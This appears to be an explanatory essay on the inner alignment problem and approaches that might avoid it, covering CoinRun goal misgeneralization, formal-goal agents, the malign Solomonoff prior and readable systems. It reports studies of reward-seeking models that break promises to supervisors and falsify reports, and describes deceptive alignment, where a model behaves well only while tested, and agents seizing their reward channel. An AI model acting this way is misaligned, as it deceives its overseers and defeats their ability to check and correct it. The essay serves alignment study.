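# Alignment approaches that avoid the inner alignment problem, and whether whole brain emulation is one of them

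## What the inner alignment problem is, and what would count as avoiding it

The inner alignment problem is how to make a trained AI system pursue the objective its developers trained it on, and not some other goal that scored equally well in training. It arises because developers of modern AI choose a measure of success and let an automatic procedure adjust a neural network until it scores well, instead of writing goals into the system directly. They then use the network in situations that training never covered. Nobody can yet inspect a finished network and determine what goal it is pursuing.

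Most research on the inner alignment problem aims to solve it through better training or better ways of inspecting networks. A smaller body of work looks for approaches that avoid it, such as agents whose goal is a mathematical expression, programs built from parts that people can read, systems whose outputs are accepted only with a proof, and models that predict without acting. The oddest candidate is whole brain emulation (WBE), a program that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain, so that it behaves as that brain would and for the same reasons. Its goals would be those of the person it copies. Whether any of these approaches avoids the problem depends on what causes it.

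### Training as a search

A neural network is a fixed formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Each setting of the weights gives a different program, so training is a search through an enormous set of possible programs. The developer supplies examples or a simulated environment, along with a rule for scoring behaviour, which is either a loss that measures error or, in reinforcement learning, a reward. The usual search procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would improve the score and makes that change. Because the score depends only on what the network does and the examples are finite, many different programs can share the best score.

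*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms used to describe the problem. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that rate highly on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and so is a program that plans routes. A bottle cap isn't one, because the search for a shape that would keep water in the bottle was done by a person. Most image classifiers don't run a search either. But gradient descent might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, or more plainly a learned optimizer.

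Once a learned optimizer exists there are two objectives. The base objective is the score that training uses to choose among networks. The mesa-objective is whatever the chosen network uses to choose among its own actions. On the simplifying assumption that the network plans perfectly for its own objective, the relation is:

chosen weights = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

where π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

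Here θ stands for the weights and π_θ for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that they produce. The first line does not include O_mesa, the objective behind the policy. Training scores the policy and affects O_mesa only through it.

The outer alignment problem is choosing a base objective that expresses what people want, and the inner alignment problem is closing the gap between that objective and the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest dust to collect is on the floor, so the robot cleans and scores well. Later it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

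Why would training produce a learned optimizer at all, when it could produce a bundle of good habits? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy calculation. Suppose the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training can supply P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. A network able to do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) of those bits to find, and training spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then gets

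(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in all. It follows that one more bit of internal search is worth having so long as it costs training fewer than N bits. In a varied world N is huge, and almost any price is worth paying. The model makes what its inventors themselves call questionable assumptions, and in 2019 they expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the day. They also warned that without a precise definition of "optimizer" it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one.

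Experiments since then have mostly studied goal misgeneralization, which is easier to observe. It occurs when a model competently pursues an unintended goal in situations that differ from training. The model doesn't need to run an internal search to do this, since a set of habits can also produce behavior that pursues the wrong goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration of the inner alignment problem uses a small network that plays a video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a two-dimensional level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

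On every one of those levels, a run that achieves the goal "get the coin" also achieves the goal "go right" and earns 10, while a run that fails at one fails at both and earns nothing. The rewards therefore give gradient descent no basis for favouring either goal, and adding any number of levels of the same kind does not change this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, the standard agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps and still learned the wrong goal. The agent learns one goal rather than the other because the network and the training procedure favour whatever is easier to learn.

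Going right was easier to learn than getting the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. The coin still influenced the agent slightly, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than a player who couldn't see it would have. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic, the part of the system that learns to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. So the two trained parts of the system had learned different wrong goals.

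Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and more randomization helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. But this fix requires knowing which coincidence to break, and intuition is a poor guide to that. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour matters more than shape.

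*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite tendency. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, most of them unlike anything in its training. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The choices were also surprisingly orderly, although training had not required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent and fitted the scores on part of the data. In about 90% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Agents trained in two stages also tended to keep their goals from the first stage after the second.

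A large language model is harder to test than these toy agents, because it has no equivalent of the coin that researchers can move. A model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that does whatever earns a high score, wherever the grader (the automatic process that scores outputs in training) scores accurately. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used copies saved partway through the training of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

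They trained one copy further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that described the grader as rewarding task completion at any cost and OpenAI's leadership as insisting on honesty. A second copy got documents with the two preferences swapped. Both then faced a coding job in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then break that promise to complete the work. A copy from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a copy from early in the run, the rates were 40% and 24%. Each rate comes from about 300 trials, and a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

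Averaged across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence also grew over the run when the preferences were neutral, such as single versus double quotation marks. Results for conflicts between other parties, such as users versus leadership, changed comparatively little. On two of the four main tests, the rise was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The researchers had previously tested the method on models they trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party in most cases.

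The result has limits. The public never used these copies, o3 is no longer a leading model, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that their documents made honesty more prominent in general. Still, honest behaviour in the late copy depended heavily on a belief about marking. Højmark and colleagues also explain why the CoinRun remedy may not carry over. In CoinRun, an agent that runs right misses its reward when the coin is moved, whereas a model that correctly anticipates the grader gets full marks on every training case, including any that developers add to catch it.

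### Three conditions and three questions

Three conditions combine to produce the problem.

The range of candidate systems is wide enough to include competent programs with the wrong goals, since a large network can implement many different programs. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a table with a separate stored answer for every input, by contrast, can never be a learned optimizer.

Training selects systems only by their behaviour, so it can fail to separate two goals even when the data could in principle distinguish them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that is rewarded when a lamp lights up. The only way to light the lamp is to press a button, which always turns it on ten seconds later. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But a system that values button presses and a system that values light would both press the button as often as they can, so training favours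 neither.

Nobody can yet read a trained network well enough to tell what goal it has learned. A developer who could look inside the CoinRun agent and find "go right" would discard it. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered selecting networks by their internal workings and judged this out of reach. Researchers can read more today. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that Anthropic ran on the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8. It found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. This is useful evidence about what a network represents, but it falls well short of showing what the network would do without a grader.

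The conditions suggest what to ask of any approach that claims to avoid the problem:

- Where is the goal stored?
- What put it there?
- Can a person check it?

The CoinRun agent's goal is spread across its weights in an unknown form. Gradient descent put it there using reward, and people discovered what it was only by moving the coin. A conventional route planner's goal is a formula for scoring routes, which a programmer wrote in the source code and other programmers can read. If the formula is bad (it might ignore tolls), that is an outer alignment failure, and it is visible in the code.

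An approach *avoids* the problem if at least one of the conditions fails for whatever part of the system holds the goal. Hubinger and colleagues allowed for this possibility, writing that solving inner alignment might not be necessary if developers could prevent learned optimizers from arising. An approach *contains* the problem if it leaves an opaque network with unknown goals in place but limits the effects of those goals, for example by accepting only outputs that someone can verify. Containment may be enough for some purposes, but it has to hold every time.

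A design can also move the problem to another component. Suppose developers write the search procedure by hand and train a network only to predict how much reward each outcome would bring. This makes the planner readable and seems to isolate the goal in the reward model, but that model is learned, and Hubinger and colleagues note that a learned model of the objective is still underdetermined outside the training data. The planner will competently pursue any errors in it. Proposals that seem to avoid the problem often contain a component of this kind. Even a goal written as mathematics must be applied to hypotheses about the world, and some of those hypotheses may contain agents with their own goals.

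By this standard, the best-known alignment methods for language models do not avoid the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's preferences between a model's answers supply the reward. In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a judge's verdict supplies it. With a written constitution, a model assesses answers against a list of principles, and training favours the answers that comply. All of these methods can improve the training signal, which is the outer half of the problem, but they still use gradient descent to find an opaque network that scores well on that signal. A perfect signal would not change this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that even when labels are always correct, a system could learn to give either the correct label or the label that its human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but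 they differ on cases where the engineer would be wrong.

### Is the inner/outer split a good one?

Some researchers think that the division into inner and outer problems does more harm than good. The fullest case is Alex Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. Turner reads the split as a plan to find an objective so exact that a very capable optimizer could safely pursue it, then make the AI care about that objective and nothing else. He thinks each step may be harder than alignment itself, and that neither is needed. For example, an agent that cares about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds its plan will yield, rather than about diamonds, has every reason to look for plans that fool the grader. Turner argues that developers should aim for an agent that cares about diamonds directly, and use reward to shape its values.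 The reward need not resemble the values it produces. He adds that human values, the only human-compatible values known to have arisen in a general intelligence, did not come from faithful adoption of a reward signal. This point also bears on brain-like learners.

The o3 results lend this complaint some support, because the same model can be called inner-aligned or inner-misaligned depending on how the training objective is defined. If the objective is the grader's score, a model that pursues a high score is inner-aligned, and the fault is in outer alignment. If the objective is the honest, useful work that the score was supposed to track, the model is inner-misaligned.

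But the plan Turner attacks is only one reading of the split. In an appendix he reports a looser one from Hubinger, who would be satisfied if a reward for reaching gold coins produced an agent that really pursues gold coins, even though a clever display could fool the person giving the reward. Turner disagrees with this version less and thinks it is compatible with some of his own accounts of how values form. They still disagree about how much extra reward data it would take to rule out an agent that also likes silver coins. On either view, somebody has to know what cognition the reward has produced, and Turner considers shaping good cognition in trained networks the bottleneck. The three questions above do not depend on the split, because they apply equally to a mesa-objective and to a loose collection of learned motives.

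Jacob Cannell, who writes on deep learning and the brain, objects that "inner alignment" is mostly alignment researchers' own name for what machine learning has long called generalization error, the gap between performance on training data and performance on new data. He is partly right, since goal misgeneralization is a failure to generalize.

The older term covers two different failures. An agent that gets stuck at the first obstacle and one that runs past the coin both collect nothing, so their error is the same. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Paul Christiano distinguished the two in 2018. He called a generalization failure benign if the agent stops being capable in the new situation, and malign if it stays capable but pursues an unintended objective. Langosco and colleagues showed that this distinction can be measured. In a small grid world,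 they calculated the probability that a given path came from a goal-directed agent. It was 0.9999 both for an agent that worked correctly and for one that headed for the goal's old location, but 0.07 for one that had lost its competence. The malign failure is more dangerous because a capable system can steer towards arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

Measured generalization error would not reveal what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a learned optimizer understands its training well enough to behave as its developers wish, and does so for as long as that serves some other goal. Such a system would score as well on held-out tests as on the training data because it had modelled the tests, and it would behave differently only once it judged that nobody was testing it.

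## Agents whose goal is written as mathematics

The most direct way to keep training from determining a system's goal is to write the goal down. An agent built this way has a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and a utility function U, an explicit rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. A planner uses both to choose actions.

The planner takes each available action in turn. The world model gives a probability to every outcome w that might follow, and the planner multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total. Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, writes the rule as choosing the action a that maximizes

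E[ U(w) | do(a) ]

where do(a) means that the agent makes a happen, as opposed to merely finding out that it happened.

Suppose a programmer gives the CoinRun agent a U of 1 if the character touches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. The coin is on a ledge. The world model gives a 2% chance of touching it by running to the end wall and a 90% chance by climbing, so the agent climbs, even though the coin was next to the wall on every earlier level. The world model may well have learned from those levels, but it learned by comparing its predictions with what happened, which doesn't change U. As with the route planner, the goal is a line of source code that a person wrote and other people can read.

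All this relies on the unsafe assumptions that U can be applied to whatever the world model produces and that the world model contains nothing with aims of its own.

### AIXI, the idealized case

Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000 as the limiting case of a planning agent, one with unlimited computing power. In each round AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. Its world model is made up of every program that could be generating the percepts. In round t, with m as the last round, its choice is

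a_t = argmax over a_t Σ(e_t) … max over a_m Σ(e_m) [ r_t + … + r_m ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over every program q that would produce those percepts in response to those actions. The program's length in bits is ℓ(q), so each extra bit halves its weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards. The alternating maxima and sums mean AIXI plans to act as well as possible in every later round, whatever it perceives in between.

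AIXI has no gap between reward and goal, because the formula makes reward the goal. Turner's point that a reward need not resemble the values it produces is about trained networks, so it doesn't apply to AIXI. But that doesn't make AIXI safe, because the reward is a number arriving on an input channel, and a capable agent could keep it high by seizing the channel. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* raises this worry about reward maximizers in general, and contrasts them with an AI whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs.

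The formula also depends on the programming language in which the lengths are measured. This matters little in the long run for prediction alone because, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains, changing the language changes the length of the shortest program for a given string by at most a constant. AIXI has no comparable guarantee, and an unlucky or hostile choice of language can make it behave very badly.

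### What U could be

Nobody knows how to write human values as a formula. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) avoids this problem by defining U as the result of a procedure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "indirect normativity", which means telling an AI how to find the right values instead of what they are.

The definition combines H, a mathematical description of one particular person's brain, with T, an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory. H can give T instructions and read the results for as long as it likes. At the end the person enters a number, and that number is U. In the discussion under his summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano expects the person to create a very pleasant place to work, and perhaps a community of colleagues, before starting on the question.

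The AI could influence the number even though mathematics already fixes it. The person can use T to simulate worlds like ours, including the AI, and can set the number according to how the AI behaves there. This gives the AI a reason to behave as the person would want.

Nobody has to run the computation that defines U. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which determines n even though nobody can count that far. An AI could likewise form beliefs about U without calculating it. For example, people are confident that the person in the definition would disapprove of torture, and an AI that reasons as well as they do should be able to conclude the same.

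One commenter on Christiano's summary disputed that last step with a thought experiment. The definition picks out H as a model that explains a set of brain scans. If the scans are replaced with their cryptographic hash, a short string from which they could be recovered only by an impossibly long search, the definition still picks out the same U, and people can still predict that U rates torture as bad. But the AI can't work this out from the definition, so people must be drawing on what they know about people. Christiano had already proposed that an AI unable to do this reasoning itself could use people's models of one another or ask them. The commenter suspected that an AI would at first lack the computing power to form a usable model of a human, and didn't see how asking could work either, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally.

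An AI that doesn't yet know what U favours still has a reason to gather computing power to find out, and several commenters worried about what it would do to the world in the meantime. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises a different objection, that seemingly technical decisions about the brain model are moral decisions. For example, hunger might be left out of H because it makes people less charitable, but the capacity to go hungry may also be part of why people feel for others. Over centuries of simulated reflection, small choices like this could change the answer completely.

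Christiano wrote that his definition was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He also wrote that it was not an adequate solution to AI control.

Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", also defines the goal by what a person would conclude, but it starts from an event in the real world. A user receives a question in a file, thinks about it for a fixed period, and saves an answer in another file. The AI's goal refers to the answer the user would have saved if the first file had contained a different question. The user could use these hypothetical intervals to work on the problem of what the AI should do. Leake and Persson write out the whole scheme as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* and believe that most of the critical details are in place.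 Leake's organization, Orthogonal, plans to pair this goal with an AI that can pursue any formal goal it is given.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy works on more foundational theory. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents good enough to support proofs about what an AI will do. Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI* introduces the agenda for beginners. One of Kosoy's proposals for U, called PreDCA, would have the AI use mathematical definitions to work out which agent in the world is its user and what utility function that user has.

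Much of the agenda deals with a weakness of AIXI. AIXI learns well because its list of hypotheses includes the true program, but a real agent is smaller than the world, so its list never does. Kosoy's framework, infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that can leave parts of the world unspecified. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast episode, gives the example of a sequence whose even bits follow a pattern and whose odd bits the agent can't predict. An ordinary Bayesian might treat each odd bit as a fair coin toss. If two thirds of the odd bits then turn out to be zeros, the Bayesian has ruled out what happened. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can specify the even bits and allow the odd ones to be anything. The agent then picks the action that does best in the worst case the set allows.

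In 2025 Alexander Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for learners of this sort, which limit how much worse the learners do than the best available policy. This is progress in learning theory, but it is still several steps away from an AI that anyone could give a goal.

### When U and the world model have no common terms

Suppose someone wants an AI to make diamonds, and defines U as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The formula works if the world model contains a list of atoms. If the world model has learned a better physics in which the basic objects are fields, there are no atoms on which to evaluate U. If the world model is a neural network, its state is a long list of unlabelled numbers, and somebody has to find out which of them, if any, represent carbon.

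A second network trained to translate the world model's states into the terms of U would have the same weakness as a learned reward model. It might classify as a diamond anything that registers as one on the lab's instruments, and the planner would exploit the error.

Stuart Armstrong, who studies how an AI should extend its concepts when its picture of the world changes, calls the general problem model splintering. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he describes a continuum of cases, from a slightly unfamiliar place to a change in the AI's basic categories. An old concept may have one clear extension to the new situation or several, and if it has several, the old definition doesn't determine which to use.

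QACI was designed with this difficulty in mind. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* argues that defining diamonds robustly is harder than alignment itself, and that a goal should refer to pieces of data instead. A file is the same pattern of bits whether the world is made of atoms or of fields. But the AI still has to find the file. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* does this with a "carver", a function that splits a hypothetical world into the file and everything else, so that another file can take its place. A carving nearly always returns garbage when applied to other worlds, and the hope is that the carvings that work will outweigh the noise from the rest. No experiment supports this so far, and it is a lot to rely on in the part of the design that defines the AI's goal.

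Kosoy addresses this by choosing the language of the hypotheses in advance. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis describes the physical world and the computations that take place in it, and U is defined over those computations. The terms of the agent's goal can then keep their meaning when it learns new physics. But developers must build the world model in this form, and nobody builds large world models that way now.

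### Agents inside the predictor

Even with a well-defined U and a perfect translation, an agent needs good predictions to choose well. AIXI gets its predictions from a version of Solomonoff induction, which gives every program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ) and discards programs that the data contradict. Suppose the data so far are 0101, the shortest surviving program that continues with 0 has 10 bits, and the shortest that continues with 1 has 14. Ignoring all other programs, the odds that the next bit is 0 are 2^4 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

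Christiano argued that this method of prediction is "malign", and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains his reasoning in detail. The method penalizes programs only for their length, not for their running time. A program that runs a whole universe from its beginning may be shorter than one that describes a single room, because the laws of a universe can be simpler than the contents of a room. Some short programs will run universes in which intelligent life evolves.

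The inhabitants of such a universe may discover that their physics is very simple. They can then infer that their world is a program with significant weight for anyone in another universe who makes decisions by Solomonoff induction. If they care about what happens there, they can look for a simple way in which a program might read output from their world, such as sampling one location at regular intervals, and take control of that location. They simulate the people who are relying on the predictor and reproduce the data those people are recording, so their program is right every time and keeps its weight. When those people face a decision that the inhabitants care about, such as what program to write and run next, the inhabitants change the output.

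Suppose the data is the feed from a camera in a laboratory. The intended program simulates our universe and reads off the camera's output. The rival program simulates a simpler universe whose inhabitants imitate that output.

| What the bits describe | Intended program | Rival program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 400 | 112 |
| Where to read the output | 600 | 16 |
| Which data the inhabitants imitate | – | 892 |
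| Total | 1,000 | 1,020 |

The figures 112 and 16 are based on an estimate in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules. In that estimate, the rules, a starting pattern and a sampling method take about 16 bytes in total. The other figures are invented. Singling out our camera takes 892 bits if the inhabitants choose at random among everything they could imitate.

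The rival is 20 bits longer than the intended program, so it has about a millionth of the weight, which is too little to notice. But the inhabitants choose selectively. They can ignore every universe whose version of the predictor gives their own world little weight. By the article's guess, this leaves between one in a million and one in a billion, which saves 20 to 30 bits. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, which saves another 10 bits if one decision in a thousand is important.

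With the smaller saving, the rival is 990 bits long, 10 fewer than the intended program. It therefore gets 2^10, or about a thousand, times the weight, and the predictor assigns 99.9% probability to whatever the inhabitants choose to output. The odds would be reversed if the intended program were 20 bits shorter, and nobody can measure any of these quantities to within 20 bits.

A program that predicts accurately and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches. The switch results from the inhabitants' plan, and the program contains only their physics, so it needs no extra code for the switch. Similarly, a network with a goal and some understanding of its situation doesn't need a separate instruction to deceive, which makes deceptive alignment hard to rule out by favouring simple networks.

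The problem can also affect the goal itself. Christiano's definition of U includes a search for a model that explains some brain scans. If that search ranks models by length, the person whose reflection defines the AI's values might be a simulation controlled by somebody else. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a version of this idea in which people, in desperation, use the Solomonoff prior to construct a utility function for the entire future. Outsiders would want to control this decision more than any other, because no decision could matter more.

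### Replies to the argument

The inhabitants of different universes might not cancel each other out, even if they want different things. Weight falls so fast with length that one simple universe might dominate any given decision. Even a hundred equally strong groups could take turns, with each acting on a random 1% of occasions.

A more promising reply is to penalize programs for their running time. The speed prior adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, so a universe that runs for 2^200 steps before it produces anything useful gets a 200-bit penalty. That is far larger than the margins in the table. But the intended program also runs a universe, so the prior would reject it too and favor approximations that need less computation. It is unclear whether those would be safe, because they could include learned optimizers again. Evan Hubinger has argued that a fast program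 might work by searching for another predictor and running it, and that the inner predictor need not be as efficient as the outer one.

The users could also try to hide which version of the predictor they are using by choosing the programming language by reference to some very detailed piece of history. The inhabitants then can't work out the version without a lot of computation. In the example, they lose the 20 bits they saved by concentrating on favourable versions, so the rival goes back to 1,010 bits and a weight of about a thousandth. This fails if the inhabitants have enough computing power to simulate the history as well.

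*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* disputes the part of the story where the inhabitants take control of the output. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can have work tapes, on which the simulated universe exists, and an output tape that it only writes to. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants never get any evidence about how their world produces output. In the paper's example, the machine has 80 output instructions and each could be any of three things, which makes 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of ignorance. The inhabitants can't reduce that ignorance, however intelligent they are.

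Christiano replied that the intended program has a similar problem. Almost no output rule reads off a particular camera on Earth, and describing one that does takes many bits. Inhabitants who are trying to be read can send the same message through many channels at once, including the most energetic events in their universe and the arrangement of its matter. He thinks a simple rule is much more likely to read one of these channels than an arbitrary camera. This is a good answer to the point about ignorance, because the inhabitants only have to be easier to read than the camera.

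The critic's point about description length is harder to answer. The inhabitants gain their advantage by concentrating on important predictions, and a program could apply that filter directly. It could sample from the same prior, keep only worlds in which somebody is using the predictor to make a decision, and output what they observe. This program would have the same advantage, with nobody inside it to turn against its users. Christiano objects that making one Turing machine simulate others adds length. The critic thinks that including evolved inhabitants adds just as much. They disagree about which of the two descriptions is shorter, and neither side can write out either one.

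Kosoy thinks the argument is sound but that most people misidentify the cause. In a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she attributes the problem to "cartesian" agents, whose hypotheses are about their own inputs, rather than to the peculiarities of Solomonoff induction. A cartesian agent needs an explanation of physics and a rule connecting the physics to what it sees, and in the table that rule takes up 600 of the intended program's 1,000 bits. Simulators can put the agent's point of view somewhere very easy to describe, so "I am in a simulation" explains the agent's inputs in few bits even if it explains nothing else. A physicalist hypothesis describes the world from no particular point of view, so the simulators lose this advantage. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is intended partly to get rid of cartesian hypotheses.

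A respondent to the review doubted that an AI with humanlike motives would act on such reasoning, because no argument about simulators would persuade him to stab his family. He suggested building an AI that stops and asks when its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that an AI that stops at every small conflict will never do anything, while one that tolerates small conflicts will let the malign hypotheses through, because they are astronomically more probable from a cartesian point of view. They would be that much more probable if they saved hundreds of bits, but the critics dispute that they do.

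*The Solomonoff prior is malign is a special case of a simpler argument* supports Kosoy in one respect, since it makes the case without any sum over programs. It describes an oracle that concludes it is probably inside a simulation that takes little compute, run by somebody who wants to influence what it tells its users. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* accepts that an apparent mistake in the universal prior gives the argument some credence, but keeps many reservations. A commenter on that post suspects that the problem is mostly one of decision theory, because an agent could believe that simulators were trying to manipulate it and still refuse to do what they want.

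### Networks, or any wide search

The predictor in this argument meets all three conditions for the inner alignment problem, even though it has no weights and nobody trained it by gradient descent. It considers every program, it keeps or discards programs purely by their output, and nobody could look through a program that simulates a universe and find out what its inhabitants want. So the problem can arise outside neural networks, in any search that is wide enough to include agents and that selects only on results.

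It is less clear how likely this is in a particular search. The CoinRun agent's wrong goal is an experimental result, but the malign prior is an argument about a machine that can't exist. A neural network does too little computation for each prediction to run a universe, so the argument doesn't apply to it literally. Still, Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to the assumptions built into neural networks, and Kosoy expects trouble from any powerful learner that prefers simple explanations and can reason about who might be simulating it. Even a weaker claim causes difficulty for the designs in this section. If the world model comes from a wide search, people can read U to learn what the planner is aiming for, but not whether something in the world model is steering the predictions. These designs move the inner alignment problem from the goal to the world model, and they avoid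 it only if the developers can also tell what the world model contains.

None of these designs is close to a working system. No computer can run AIXI. AIXI-tl, a version with limits on program length and running time, is computable in principle, but it works through every program up to the length limit. Even at 1,000 bits, the length of the intended program in the example, that is around 10^301 programs for each action, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Indirect normativity needs a mathematical description of a brain, which nobody has, and an AI able to reason about it. QACI needs an AI that accepts a formal goal, and no such AI exists.

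A developer building an explicit utility maximizer today would have to use a neural network as the world model, perhaps one trained to approximate a Bayesian predictor. The utility function U would then be a readable formula applied to the outputs of an opaque network.

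## Systems built from parts that people can read

A readable utility function is of limited use if the rest of the system is opaque. Making the whole system readable, including the world model and the planner, removes the third condition for the inner alignment problem, which is that nobody can tell what goal a system has.

Suppose the CoinRun agent were a program of a few dozen lines. One line tells the character to move right until it reaches a wall, and no line mentions the coin. Anyone reading the code would notice the mistake without having to move the coin. This only works if the program people read is the one that runs, and if they understand it well enough to predict what it will do in untested situations.

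### Writing the knowledge by hand

For decades, many AI researchers tried to build intelligence from symbols. Programmers wrote facts and rules in a formal language, and an inference engine drew conclusions from them. The longest test of this approach is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to record the common sense that people rarely state. Lenat reported in *CYC* (1995) that a person-century of work had produced about a million handwritten axioms covering some 100,000 concepts.

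Systems built from readable parts appeal to people worried about hidden goals, because a planner built this way would get its goal from a line that a person had written. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that the company Lucid was developing from Cyc for the Cleveland Clinic. A doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a pericardial window, an operation to drain fluid from around the heart. The system was supposed to find the patients and give the reasoning that led to each one. If a rule was wrong, somebody could find and correct it.

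Cyc found other clients too, including the CIA and Goldman Sachs. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu estimates that it had accumulated 30 million rules after 40 years, using $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, with no evidence of general intelligence. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called it "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use Cyc himself.

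Cyc's history bears on whether anyone can write down knowledge of the world compactly. Some of that knowledge compresses very well. Suppose Cyc already has 10,000 rules that place groups of animals and plants in larger groups. A programmer would need about 100 million more rules to state separately that no mouse is a moose, and so on for every other pair. A single rule can replace all of these: two groups have no members in common unless the classification puts one inside the other.

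Other knowledge is harder to write as rules. Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut* quotes David Auerbach's example, "cats have four legs". Some cats have lost a leg and a mutant might have five, so the rule needs exceptions, and writing exceptions for every such rule made the work grow rapidly. When Cyc had 5 million assertions, Lenat said it would need 100 million to reason like a human.

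Lenat didn't intend for all of Cyc's knowledge to be written by hand. He expected Cyc, once it knew enough, to learn from texts and from its own scientific experiments, as Liu explains in a passage quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025). Cyc never reached that point. If it had, an automatic process would have written most of its knowledge, though still in a language that people could read.

Two thousand person-years of work on Cyc failed to produce a compact rulebook for common sense, while networks trained on text acquired far more general ability without anyone writing the rules. This doesn't prove that such a rulebook is impossible. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Lenat argued in a late paper for building a commonsense engine like Cyc into large language models, which would put an opaque network back into the system.

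### Turning a trained network into code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose using neural networks to discover algorithms and then replacing the networks with ordinary software. They argue that networks are powerful because they are easy to train, not because they are opaque. A small change to a weight changes the score smoothly, so gradient descent has a direction to follow, whereas a search through all possible Python programs does not. Once training has found a good algorithm, they expect that conventional code could run it with no loss of performance.

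Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways of getting the code. The first is for the model to write down what it has learned, much as physicists can write equations for falling objects without knowing how their own brains work. But humans are the only species that does this fairly well, and Tegmark and Omohundro worry that a model might have to be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to match people at most kinds of thinking, before it could put all its knowledge into code. By then it might be too late. The second way is for another AI to examine the trained network and extract the algorithm.

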